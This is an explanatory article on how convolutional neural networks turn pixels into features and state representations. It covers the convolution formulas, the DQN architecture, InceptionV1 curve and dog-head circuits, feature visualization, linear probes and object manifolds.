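# How deep neural networks turn pixels into features and features into a representation of state

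## What are pixels, layers, features and states?

A deep neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps, called layers, that turns one list of numbers into another. In a network for images, the first list holds the brightness of every pixel. The last holds the output the designers want, such as a score for "cat" or an estimate of how many points a move in a video game will bring. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the steps in between by adjusting the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, a little at a time until the outputs are right often enough. The intermediate numbers often carry recognizable information. Early layers of image networks contain detectors for edges, and later ones contain detectors for textures, parts of things and whole objects. In networks that play games, researchers have also found information about the situation behind the picture,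 such as where a ball is heading or what an opponent threatens.

A researcher may be able to work out the ball's direction from the numbers in some layer even if the network doesn't use that information to pick a move. Much of the research tries to determine whether the network uses it.

### From brightness values to a feature map

A grayscale image is a grid of numbers, commonly running from 0 for black to 255 for white. A color image is three such grids, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Nothing in these grids marks an object. A white ball on a dark background is a clump of high numbers among low ones, and when the ball moves, the clump appears in different cells. To find the ball anywhere on the screen, a network needs an operation that works the same way at every position, and convolution does this.

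A convolutional layer uses a small grid of weights called a filter (or kernel). The filter slides across the image, and at each position every weight is multiplied by the pixel beneath it and the products are added to give one number (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). For example, suppose a 3×3 filter whose rows are all (−1, 0, 1) is over a patch with 10 in the left column and 200 in the right. Each row contributes −10 + 0 + 200 = 190, so the three rows add up to 570. Swapping the two values gives −570. On a uniform patch, however bright, the negative and positive weights cancel and the result is 0. This filter therefore detects vertical edges, and the sign of its output shows which side is brighter.

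The filter then slides along a strip six pixels wide whose columns have the values 10, 10, 10, 200, 200 and 200. It fits in four positions and outputs 0, 570, 570 and 0. This grid of outputs, one for each position, is a feature map.

Two small steps follow. The network adds a constant, the bias, and then applies a nonlinear function, usually the rectifier or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to 0. The −570 from the reversed edge becomes 0, so the network needs a second filter with opposite signs to pick up edges of that kind. The rectifier looks like a detail, but without some nonlinearity depth would buy nothing, since two linear steps in a row amount to a single linear step. Altogether, the output at row *i* and column *j* of a feature map is

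$$a_{i,j} = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_{c,u,v}\; x_{c,\;si+u,\;sj+v}\Big)$$

where *x* is the input, *c* runs over its channels, *u* and *v* run over the cells of the filter, *w* are the weights, *b* is the bias and *s* is the step size of the slide. (Strictly speaking this is cross-correlation, because a true convolution flips the filter first. As Dumoulin and Visin point out, the distinction stops mattering once the filter is learned.)

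A unit is the place in the network that computes one such number, and the number is its activation. A convolutional layer applies many filters in parallel and so produces a stack of feature maps, which the next layer treats as its channels. The sum over *c* combines these maps. For example, a second-layer filter can respond to a corner by putting positive weight on a horizontal-edge map and a vertical-edge map at neighboring positions. Convolution also requires few weights. The edge filter above uses the same nine weights at every position, whereas a unit with its own connection to every pixel of an 84×84 image needs 7,056.

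### Stride, pooling and receptive fields

The filter can move more than one pixel at a time. Its step size *s* is called the stride, and for an input of width *i* and a filter of width *k* the output has width ⌊(*i* − *k*)/*s*⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. Even at stride 1, the maps shrink a little with every layer because the filter must stay inside its input. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5×5 filters reduce a 240×240 image to 200×200, removing about 30% of its area, all of it at the edges. Designers can prevent this by adding a border of zeros, known as padding.

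Pooling is another way to shrink feature maps. A pooling layer slides a window over a map and keeps only a summary of each window, usually the maximum or the average. The strip's four outputs were 0, 570, 570, 0, so their maximum is 570. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the outputs become 570, 570, 0, 0, and the maximum is still 570. Pooling therefore preserves the fact that an edge is somewhere in the window but loses its exact position. That loss is often acceptable for naming the object in a photograph, but it may not be for hitting a ball with a paddle.

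Each layer draws on a patch of the one before, so the region of the original image that can affect a unit grows with depth. This region is the unit's receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width for a plain chain of *L* layers with filter widths *k* and strides *s*:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{m=1}^{l-1} s_m$$

Each layer widens the receptive field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the distance in pixels between neighboring inputs to that layer. Strides in early layers increase this distance, so they enlarge the receptive fields of all later layers. The formula gives the receptive field's maximum size, but pixels within it do not have equal influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence has a Gaussian (bell-shaped)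 distribution and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field.

### Where the layered design came from

The term "receptive field" is older than neural networks. Physiologists used it first for the area of the body's surface where a stimulus can set off a reflex, and later for the part of the retina that drives a given nerve cell. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 303 single cells in anesthetized cats while they projected patterns of light onto a screen. They classed 233 of the cells as simple. A simple cell has excitatory and inhibitory regions lying side by side, and for some of these cells the best stationary stimulus was an edge placed exactly on the boundary between the two. Diffuse light over the whole field produced little or no response, because the regions nearly balanced,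 just as the weights of the filter above sum to zero. The other 70 cells were complex. One of them responded to a horizontal slit of light, and it made little difference whereabouts in the upper or lower half of the field the slit fell. (The split is less clean than the counts suggest. Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and they allowed that some of these might have shown complex properties on further study.)

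*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) turned this into a computer model. It alternates layers of S-cells, which match local patterns using shared weights, with layers of C-cells, which respond to the same pattern over a small range of positions. These layers correspond to convolution and pooling, respectively. The model adjusted its weights without labels, which Fukushima called "learning without a teacher". Fukushima reported that after repeated exposure to a set of patterns, each pattern activated a single C-cell in the last layer, regardless of where the pattern appeared.

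The neocognitron had no way to fit all its layers to one goal. Backpropagation provided one by computing how much each weight in the network contributes to the error at the output, so that training can adjust every weight to reduce that error. By 1989 Yann LeCun's group was training convolutional networks this way on handwritten digits, and from 1996 a later version read checks in American banks. Few computer vision researchers used the approach until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet in the ImageNet competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet had five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every activation of the layer before. Its creators trained its roughly 60 million weights on 1.2 million images using two gaming graphics cards. The correct label was among its top five guesses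 for all but 15.3% of the test images, an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. During training, many of its first-layer filters became oriented edge detectors, although nobody had designed them to be.

### A complete network: DQN

The same kind of network can also choose actions. DQN, short for deep Q-network, is a program that plays games on the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published its best-known version in *Nature* in 2015. Its input is four successive screens, in grayscale at 84×84 pixels. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes its forerunner, which already reduced the console's 210×160 color picture to that size. The formulas above account for every number in the 2015 design.

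| Stage | Filter | Stride | Output | Activations | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | – | 84×84×4 | 28,224 | – |
| Convolution 1 | 8×8 | 4 | 20×20×32 | 12,800 | 8×8 pixels |
| Convolution 2 | 4×4 | 2 | 9×9×64 | 5,184 | 20×20 pixels |
| Convolution 3 | 3×3 | 1 | 7×7×64 | 3,136 | 36×36 pixels |
| Fully connected | – | – | 512 | 512 | whole screen |
| Output | – | – | one value per action | up to 18 | whole screen |

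DQN's three convolutional layers produce feature maps with widths of (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20, (20 − 4)/2 + 1 = 9 and (9 − 3)/1 + 1 = 7. The receptive field of a first-layer unit is 8 pixels wide. The second layer adds 3 steps of 4 pixels to make 20, and the third adds 2 steps of 8 pixels to make 36. A 36-pixel square covers less than a fifth of the screen, so no convolutional unit can relate a ball on one side to a paddle on the other. Only the 512 fully connected units can, and the weights leading into them make up about 95% of the network's total. DQN also has no pooling layers, which are designed to discard information about position.

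Each output is a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward that follows from taking a given action now, with later rewards counting for less. The program usually picks the action with the highest one. Training reduces the squared difference

$$\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

where *r* is the reward just received, *s* and *s′* are the situations before and after action *a*, *a′* is a possible next action, and γ is the discount on later rewards. No term in this expression stands for a ball, a paddle or a speed. If DQN's layers come to hold such quantities, they do so because the quantities help to predict the score.

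A feature is a property of the input that a unit or a combination of units responds to, such as "dark-to-bright vertical edge". The 512 activations of the fully connected layer form a vector, which is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is given by a list of 512 weights, and the weighted sum of the activations measures how far along the direction the point lies. That sum may track a property that no single unit tracks alone.

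### What one frame leaves out

*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) uses Pong, a simple video game version of table tennis, to show the difference between what a network receives and what determines the course of the game. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next.) A single Pong frame shows the positions of the ball and the paddles but not which way the ball is moving. A ball in mid-screen may be approaching the player's paddle or leaving it, and the pixels are the same either way. Any function of that one frame must therefore return the same Q-values in both cases, even where the true values differ.

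The frame is an observation. The latent state is the full set of variables that determine how the game continues, whether or not the observation shows them. Each of these variables, such as the ball's horizontal position or its velocity, is a state variable. Hausknecht and Stone note that the console's 128 bytes of memory completely describe an Atari game's latent state. A DQN input holds 28,224 numbers, so it is highly redundant, but it may still lack an essential state variable.

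One remedy is to stack recent frames, as DQN does with four. A first-layer filter spans all four frames, so it can put negative weights on an older frame and positive weights on a newer one, and respond to movement the way the edge filter responds to contrast. Hausknecht and Stone could not identify any game among the 49 in the 2015 Atari study that stayed partially observable given four frames. This does not prove that four frames are enough for all 49, and it does not extend to games with hidden cards or rooms out of view, where the relevant information may have left the screen long ago.

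The other remedy is memory. A recurrent layer keeps a vector *h*, the hidden state, and updates it at each time step from its own previous value and the new input:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The function *f*, with its learned weights, is the same at every step. In a hand-built example, the input is the ball's horizontal position, and *h* has two entries: the current position, and the current position minus the one stored a step earlier. A ball seen at 37, 40 and 43 gives *h* = (43, 3), while a ball seen at 49, 46 and 43 gives *h* = (43, −3). The hidden states differ even though the last observation is the same.

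Hausknecht and Stone tested whether a trained network can do something similar. They replaced DQN's first fully connected layer with an LSTM (long short-term memory, a recurrent layer with learned gates that control what it stores and erases) and fed the network one frame at a time. Across nine Atari games, it did roughly as well on average as the version with four stacked frames, but results varied a lot by game. The LSTM network scored 2,875 points to the other's 519 on *Frostbite*, but 3,269 to 6,923 on *Beam Rider*. It also played well on a modified version of Pong that blanks each frame with probability one half. To see what individual LSTM units had learned, they looked up the frame sequences that activated them most. One unit peaked when the player missed the ball, and another when the ball bounced off a paddle. These examples are suggestive, but the highest activations of three sample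 units reveal little about what those units do the rest of the time, or about the rest of the layer.

A more systematic tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains on a frozen network's activations to predict a chosen variable. If the probe succeeds on new data and does better than probes trained on raw pixels or an untrained network's activations, the layer's learned features have made the variable easier to decode. In the hand-built layer above, a probe for velocity needs only the weights 0 and 1. But if whatever takes *h* as input gives the second entry a weight of zero, the velocity has no effect on any move, even though a probe can still decode it perfectly.

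## How do layers build object detectors out of edges?

InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, is a network that Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Far more accurate classifiers have since replaced it, but few networks show more clearly how edges turn into objects. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took the examples in *Zoom In* from InceptionV1 after thousands of hours studying individual units.

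The network starts with three plain convolutional layers, conv2d0 to conv2d2. Nine "mixed" layers follow, from mixed3a to mixed5b. Each mixed layer applies filters of several sizes side by side and stacks the resulting feature maps. Researchers number the units by filter, so "unit 379 of mixed3b" means one detector applied at every position.

### What the first layer detects

The first layer has 64 filters, each 7 pixels wide. *Distill*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter item on a census of the network's early units, puts 85% of these filters into two groups. One group responds to edges and lines in various orientations, and the other responds to one color beside a contrasting color.

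The edge and line filters resemble Gabor filters, which are patches of parallel stripes that fade out with distance from the center:

$$g(x,y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta)}{\lambda}+\varphi\Big)$$

Here θ sets the orientation, λ the spacing of the stripes, σ the size of the patch and φ the position of the stripes within it. The center of the patch is a bright bar when φ is 0 and a boundary between bright and dark when φ is 90 degrees. InceptionV1's Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite signs, so when an edge is reversed and the rectifier sets one filter's output to zero, the other filter still detects the edge.

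Many of the filters are messy versions of the ideal, probably because training in 2014 passed only a weak error signal back to the earliest layers. A later version of the network, trained with batch normalization, which keeps activations in a steady range, has much cleaner filters.

Why edges? Bruno Olshausen and David Field offered an influential answer in 1996, with a model that had no labels to learn from. It had to rebuild small patches *I* of nature photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns *p*, while keeping most of the weights *a* near zero. Training minimized

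$$\sum_{x,y}\Big(I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\, p_i(x,y)\Big)^2 + \beta \sum_i S(a_i)$$

where the first term is the error of the reconstruction and *S* is a penalty that grows as a weight moves away from zero. Most of the learned patterns turned into small oriented edges and bars, much like Gabor filters. In a natural scene, neighboring pixels mostly have similar values and brightness changes sharply along contours, so one edge pattern can replace many separate pixel values. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* put such learned codes at the front of models that predict how cells in a macaque's visual cortex respond. A varied set of codes gave better predictions, from less training data, than the noisy filters that convolutional networks often learn from scratch.

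InceptionV1's training has no penalty like *S*. The sparse coding result shows that edge filters suit the statistics of natural images, so it's unsurprising that a classifier also learns them. But it doesn't show that the classifier learns them for the same reason.

### Feature visualization

A researcher can easily inspect a first-layer filter by displaying its weights as a small picture, because they apply to pixels. A sixth-layer filter's weights apply to the outputs of the fifth layer, so a researcher can't interpret a picture of them without knowing what the fifth-layer units respond to.

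Feature visualization gets around this by holding the network's weights fixed and adjusting the image instead. It searches for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\,a(x) - \beta R(x)\,\big]$$

where *a*(*x*) is the activation of the chosen unit for image *x*, and *R* is a penalty on unnatural images. The program starts from random noise. It uses backpropagation to compute how a small change in each pixel would change the bracketed quantity, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560 such steps for most of their images. The target can be a unit at one position, a whole feature map, or the score of an output category.

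Researchers also search collections of photographs for the ones that activate the unit most, which is simpler than optimization. But if the top photographs all show dogs on grass, researchers can't tell from them whether the unit responds to the dogs or the grass. Optimization adds only what raises the activation, so it separates what causes the unit to respond from what happens to appear alongside it.

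Without the penalty the method fails. The result is an image full of fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly and looks like nothing at all. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't claim to understand this fully, though they trace part of it to strides and pooling, which leave checkerboard patterns in the computed pixel changes. They sort the remedies, known as regularization, into three families:

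- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighboring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They also suppress real edges.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can accumulate. In their own runs the shifts were up to 16 pixels and the rotations up to 5 degrees.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second model, trained on real photographs, considers likely. The pictures look the most realistic, but it may be unclear which of the two models a given detail came from.

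They also searched over the image's spatial frequencies rather than its pixels, rescaling the frequencies to have equal energy. This reduced the noise and made the pictures form faster.

Even a well-regularized search usually finds just one image, and a unit may respond to several kinds. To find the others, the program optimizes a group of images together and rewards them for differing. For each image it computes a matrix *G* whose entries record how strongly each pair of feature maps in a layer responds at the same places, and then adds to the objective the term

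$$C = -\sum_{p}\sum_{q \neq p} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_p)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_q)}{\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G_p)\rVert\;\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G_q)\rVert}, \qquad G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\,a_j(x,y)$$

where *p* and *q* run over the images in the group and vec(*G*) is the matrix written out as one long vector. Two images with the same pattern of co-active maps lower the total, so the search pushes them apart.

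For unit 143 of mixed4a, the plain method produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. The diverse set included images without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon colored and textured a bit like dog fur. However, the diversity term can also add features unrelated to the unit, because it pushes the images to differ from each other.

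Diverse images can also show which changes don't affect a unit's response. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) examines two units in one layer of VGG-19, another image classifier. One responds to a dark grid regardless of the position or orientation of its lines. The other responds to a circular shape in many sizes and colors, but only in the lower half of its receptive field. The two units lie near opposite ends of a range from texture detectors to shape detectors.

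The appendix to *Feature Visualization* applies the method to every unit of InceptionV1 from mixed3a onward, which gives a rough picture of the whole sequence. Mixed3a and mixed3b show small local textures. Parts of objects, including dog eyes, first appear in mixed4a. Mixed4b has a unit for billiard balls and another for trees in front of sky and ground, and mixed4c has units for wheels, houses and dogs on leashes. Units in mixed4d respond to particular kinds of animal snout. After that, the pictures get harder to interpret. One unit in mixed4e responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros, which look alike, but others combine things that don't, and most visualizations of mixed5b are collages with no obvious subject. Researchers disagree about how misleading such pictures can be.

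### A census of the early layers

Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers into families, using visualizations, photographs that activated each unit, and each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The receptive fields in the table follow from InceptionV1's filter sizes and strides. For the mixed layers, they are those of the widest branch.

| Layer | Units | Receptive field | Examples of families |
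|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 pixels | Gabor filters and color contrasts (85% together) |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 11 pixels | edges regardless of which side is brighter, low-frequency patterns, hatching |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 19 pixels | lines (about 25%), tiny curves, corners, one very small circle |
| mixed3a | 256 | 59 pixels | curves, small circles and eyes, triangles, high-low frequency detectors (15 units, 6%) |
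| mixed3b | 480 | 91 pixels | larger curves (10 units, 2%), object boundaries, spirals, parted fur, crude heads |

Some of these families are easy to guess in advance, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes one that its authors had not expected to find. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and smooth, coarse patterns on the other. A sharp object against a blurred background produces that combination, and the boundary detectors in mixed3b use it as one cue among several. Unlike simple edge detectors, these boundary detectors respond in mostly the same way whether the fine detail is on the left or the right.

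Negative weights can be just as informative. One unit in mixed3a responds to black-and-white areas, and almost all of its large weights are negative and connect it to color detectors. It approximates a logical NOT, since it is active unless something colorful turns it off.

The families are less well established than a table suggests. The group studied some units for months and others for a few minutes, and it described some families as categories of convenience. Many units in mixed3b respond to certain animal parts and to much else, and fit no family neatly. As a partial check on the first two layers, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) used independent component analysis, a statistical method, to break each layer's activations into 16 components. The components showed all the variation predicted from the census, which covered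 the frequency, angle and phase of edges and four color contrasts. They were identified by looking at visualizations, so the check still involved some human judgment.

### Curve detectors

The most thoroughly studied family is a group of ten units in mixed3b. Each unit responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. A full circle of that radius would be about 120 pixels across, wider than a unit's 91-pixel receptive field, so only an arc of it fits.

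Feature visualization produces curves for all ten units, even with a diversity term that rewards images that differ from one another. On photographs, which are a harder test, unit 379 has a positive activation in about 11% of cases. The images that activate it most contain clean curves at its preferred orientation, while flatter or tilted curves activate it more weakly. Before the rectifier, its most negative values come from curves rotated more than 45 degrees from that orientation.

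Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. The groups separated well at high activations, but these are rare. Weak activations are common, and he had noticed no curve in many of the patches that produced them. When each activation is weighted by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total output. The team attributed part of the remainder to faint curves that he had missed. That's plausible, since a breakdown of the unit's inputs revealed subtle curves in many of the patches, but the photographs are still weaker evidence than the best examples suggest.

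Many of the top photographs for unit 379 also show clocks. To check that the unit wasn't detecting clocks, the team drew plain curves of varying orientation and radius. Some drawings raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The curve's color and whether it was filled in made little difference. Angles, which share edge directions with a curve, activated the unit less, but the activation grew as the team rounded the angles off. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

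The ten units detect curves at different orientations. When the team gradually rotated photographs that activated one curve detector, that detector's activation fell along a bell-shaped curve while the next unit's activation rose. Together, the ten units cover most orientations, and units that respond to two orientations help fill some of the gaps. Gorton (2024) later found more curve detectors in the gaps using sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into more directions than the layer has units.

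A curve detector's weights show how it turns its input into its output. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in stages. Gabor filters feed detectors for simple lines and tiny curves in conv2d2, which feed early curve detectors in mixed3a. Early curve and line detectors then feed the ten curve detectors in mixed3b. In this last step, each pair of connected units has a 5×5 grid of weights, with neighboring cells 8 pixels apart in the image.

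One unit in mixed3b detects arches, curves like the top of a circle. Its weights on the early detector for arches are positive along an arch-shaped path across the grid and slightly negative or zero around it. Each early detector covers a short stretch of curve, so the weighted sum is large when short stretches appear at the right places along a longer curve. The unit's weights on the early detector for the opposite orientation, a bowl, are negative along the same path. For an early detector tilted slightly to one side, the positive weights are stronger on the side of the arch with the matching tilt.

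For the next orientation in the family, the whole arrangement of weights rotates with the curve. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance, borrowing a term for functions that satisfy

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

If *g* rotates the image by a tenth of a turn, the ten activations in *f* keep approximately the same values, but each moves to the next unit. Convolution guarantees a similar property for shifts of position, but the network learned this one for rotation without the architecture requiring it.

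Early curve detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, but the mixed3b units don't. The opposing negative weights may explain this difference, because inhibition from the opposite orientation should suppress the weak response.

This account is simplified. The path between two mixed layers has a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of feature maps, followed by the 5×5 convolution. The published weights are the product of the two and leave out the rectifier between them. Each unit also has many small weights that nobody has explained. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that a curve detector occasionally responds to something other than curves.

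A more demanding test is to build the detector from the explanation alone. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote a small program that set the weights of an artificial network by rule, without training. The network has about 50,000 weights and builds up from Gabor filters through lines and early curves to full curve detectors. One rule could generate every orientation in a family, which made the job manageable. Over a range of radii and orientations, the hand-built units approximate the activations of InceptionV1's curve detectors, but they are less tolerant of different colors and textures. The explanation therefore accounts well for the geometry of curve detection, but for much less of what makes the learned units work on real photographs.

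### Parts in the right places

The arithmetic behind such a unit is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose four edge detectors lie along a quarter of a circle, from a vertical edge at the far left through two tilted ones to a horizontal edge at the top. Each outputs 1 if its edge is present and 0 otherwise. An arc unit gives each of them a weight of +1 and has a bias of −3:

$$c = \max(0,\; e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4 - 3)$$

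With all four edges present, the output is 4 − 3 = 1. With three it is 0, and with fewer the sum is negative, so the rectifier returns 0. A vertical edge at the top doesn't count toward the four, because the weight there applies to the map of horizontal edges. The unit therefore computes a logical AND over particular edges at particular places.

Real activations aren't limited to 0 and 1, so the unit only approximates an AND. Four faint edges at 0.9 give 3.6 − 3 = 0.6, and so do three strong edges at 1.2 with the fourth missing. Negative weights on edges that don't belong to the arc can help, since they lower the output when the three strong edges come from another shape. The opposing weights in the curve detectors have a similar effect.

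The same rule works one level up, with arcs in place of edges. Four arc units, each turned 90 degrees from the last and placed one in each quarter of a ring, form a circle detector when combined with weights of +1 and a bias of −3. InceptionV1 builds circles from curves in much this way at several scales. Small curves from conv2d2 make small circles in mixed3a, and large curves from mixed3b make large circles in mixed4a. If the arcs face away from the middle instead, they form a detector for what the team calls an evolute.

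By layer mixed4c, the parts are recognizable things such as windows and wheels. One unit there responds to cars, and its weights favor windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The positions matter because a detector that only counted windows and wheels would also respond to houses and bicycle shops. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs, instead of keeping one unit just for cars. This is one way polysemantic units arise.

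### A union over cases

The toy arc unit is strict about orientation. Rotate the arc by 90 degrees and its output drops to 0, although one of the three other arc units now outputs 1. A further unit can add up all four, this time at the same position and with no bias:

$$u = \max(0,\; c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)$$

This unit responds if any of the four arcs is present, so it computes a logical OR. It has the same inputs as the circle detector, also with weights of +1, but it takes them from different places and its bias subtracts a different amount from their total.

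An arc halfway between two orientations may activate none of the four arc units. Suppose it produces 0.7 in each of the nearest unit's four edge detectors, for a sum of 2.8, which is below the threshold of 3. Changing the bias to −2 lets the unit respond with 0.8, but then three perfect edges without the fourth produce a response of 1. Adding arc units at more closely spaced orientations can also close the gap, without lowering the threshold as much. InceptionV1 has curve detectors at ten orientations, with overlapping responses.

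The network's second layer, conv2d1, already contains unions. Some of its units have positive weights on several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including pairs with opposite signs, so they respond to an edge whichever side is brighter. They are also less sensitive to the edge's exact position than the individual filters are, much like the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats.

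The most elaborate union the team described is for dogs, which make up more than a hundred of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Over three layers, InceptionV1 keeps two mirrored sets of detectors, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each set has negative weights on the other, so evidence for one direction counts against the other. A unit that detects a head with a neck has positive weights on head detectors only on the side where the head belongs. Further units combine the two sets and respond to a dog's head facing either way. Their weights still depend on position, with the positive regions extending from the center in a different direction for each set so that the snouts meet at the same point.

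The network checks the layout of the face separately for each direction before combining the two cases. This takes nearly twice as many units as responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, but a unit that did that would also respond to a scrambled face. The separation is incomplete because some direct connections from detectors for parts of the head to the later detectors bypass both sets of units.

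In the middle layers, mirrored pairs of this kind are common and rotated copies become less prominent. This is probably because dogs in the photographs often face left or right but are rarely upside down.

The team could use weights like these to predict how the network would behave, then test the prediction by changing the network. When they removed the unit for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. Visualizations and photographs had indicated what the unit responds to, and removing it showed that the classifier also relies on it.

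## Why does depth make abstract properties easier to read out?

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the property "exactly one of two inputs is on". If *x*₁ and *x*₂ can each be 0 or 1, it is true for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and false for (0, 0) and (1, 1). No linear classifier can compute XOR. A linear classifier outputs "true" when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is positive. To get the two true cases right, *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* must both be positive, so their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, must be positive. To get the two false cases right, *b* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* must both be zero or less, but their sum is also *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, which would then have to be zero or less, a contradiction.

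Two hidden units solve the problem:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1+x_2-1)$$

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is a linear readout of the hidden layer, and it equals XOR. The readout works because the hidden layer moves the cases to places where a straight line separates true from false. The layer adds no information and even loses some, since (0, 1) and (1, 0) both become the point (1, 0), and no later layer can recover which input was on. Trained image networks rearrange their inputs in the same way with thousands of units and many layers, and researchers have measured the result in several ways.

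### A linear classifier at every layer

The most direct way to measure the effect of depth is to train a linear probe on each layer and compare the error rates. Alain and Bengio (2016) did this in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, training the probes to predict the same categories as the networks. One of the networks was ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier built from 16 blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. To keep the probes small, they averaged each feature map over all positions, so a probe received one number per map.

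| Blocks of ResNet-50 | Numbers per probe | Error after the first of them | Error after the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The error was 99% on the input image, compared with 99.9% for guessing among 1,000 categories. Part of the improvement could come from the size of the probes, because later blocks have more feature maps and so give the probe more inputs. But size can't explain all of it, because the error still falls from 77% to 51% between blocks 8 and 13, where the number of inputs stays at 1,024. In Inception v3, a successor to the InceptionV1 network of the previous section, Alain and Bengio gave every probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations and again saw an almost unbroken improvement with depth.

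Training only rewards the network for making the categories separable at its last layer, so the steady progress across the earlier layers is a by-product. Alain and Bengio found its regularity surprising and did not claim to explain it. They also showed that this progress doesn't always occur. They trained a deliberately bad 128-layer network, with a shortcut around the first half, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network learned the task, but their probes detected no useful signal in the bypassed half.

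Some of the effect doesn't require training. In a small convolutional network for MNIST with random weights, the probe error fell from 8% to 2%, mostly at the first rectifier. A random nonlinear layer can separate cases that a linear classifier can't, much as the hidden layer does for XOR. This is one reason probe studies need untrained networks as a control. All of these probes also predicted the network's own training target. Other properties don't necessarily become easier to decode with depth. In the board-game program AlphaZero, for example, some concepts are easiest to decode in the middle layers.

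### Object manifolds

A probe's error measures only how well one particular classification works. To see how the activations have changed, researchers study object manifolds. An object manifold is the set of activation vectors that a layer produces for all the images of one object or category. Photographs of dogs differ in pose, lighting and background, so at the pixel level the dog manifold is spread out and tangled with the cat manifold. Classification gets easier as the manifolds become small, simple and well separated, a change that neuroscientists call untangling.

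Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, turned this picture into numbers. Take a layer with *N* units and *P* objects, and assign each object at random to one of two groups. When *P* and *N* are large, there is a sharp threshold α, the classification capacity. If *P* is below α*N*, a flat boundary almost certainly exists with one group's manifolds entirely on one side and the other group's on the other. Above the threshold it almost certainly doesn't. For manifolds that consist of *M* sample points each,

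$$\frac{2}{M} \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; 2$$

Capacity reaches its upper limit when all images of an object produce the same vector, and its lower limit when an object's images have no more in common than randomly grouped points. If each manifold fills a randomly oriented *D*-dimensional subspace, the capacity is 1/(*D* + ½). A layer of 1,000 units could handle up to 2,000 objects if each is a single point, but only about 95 if each spreads without limit along ten dimensions.

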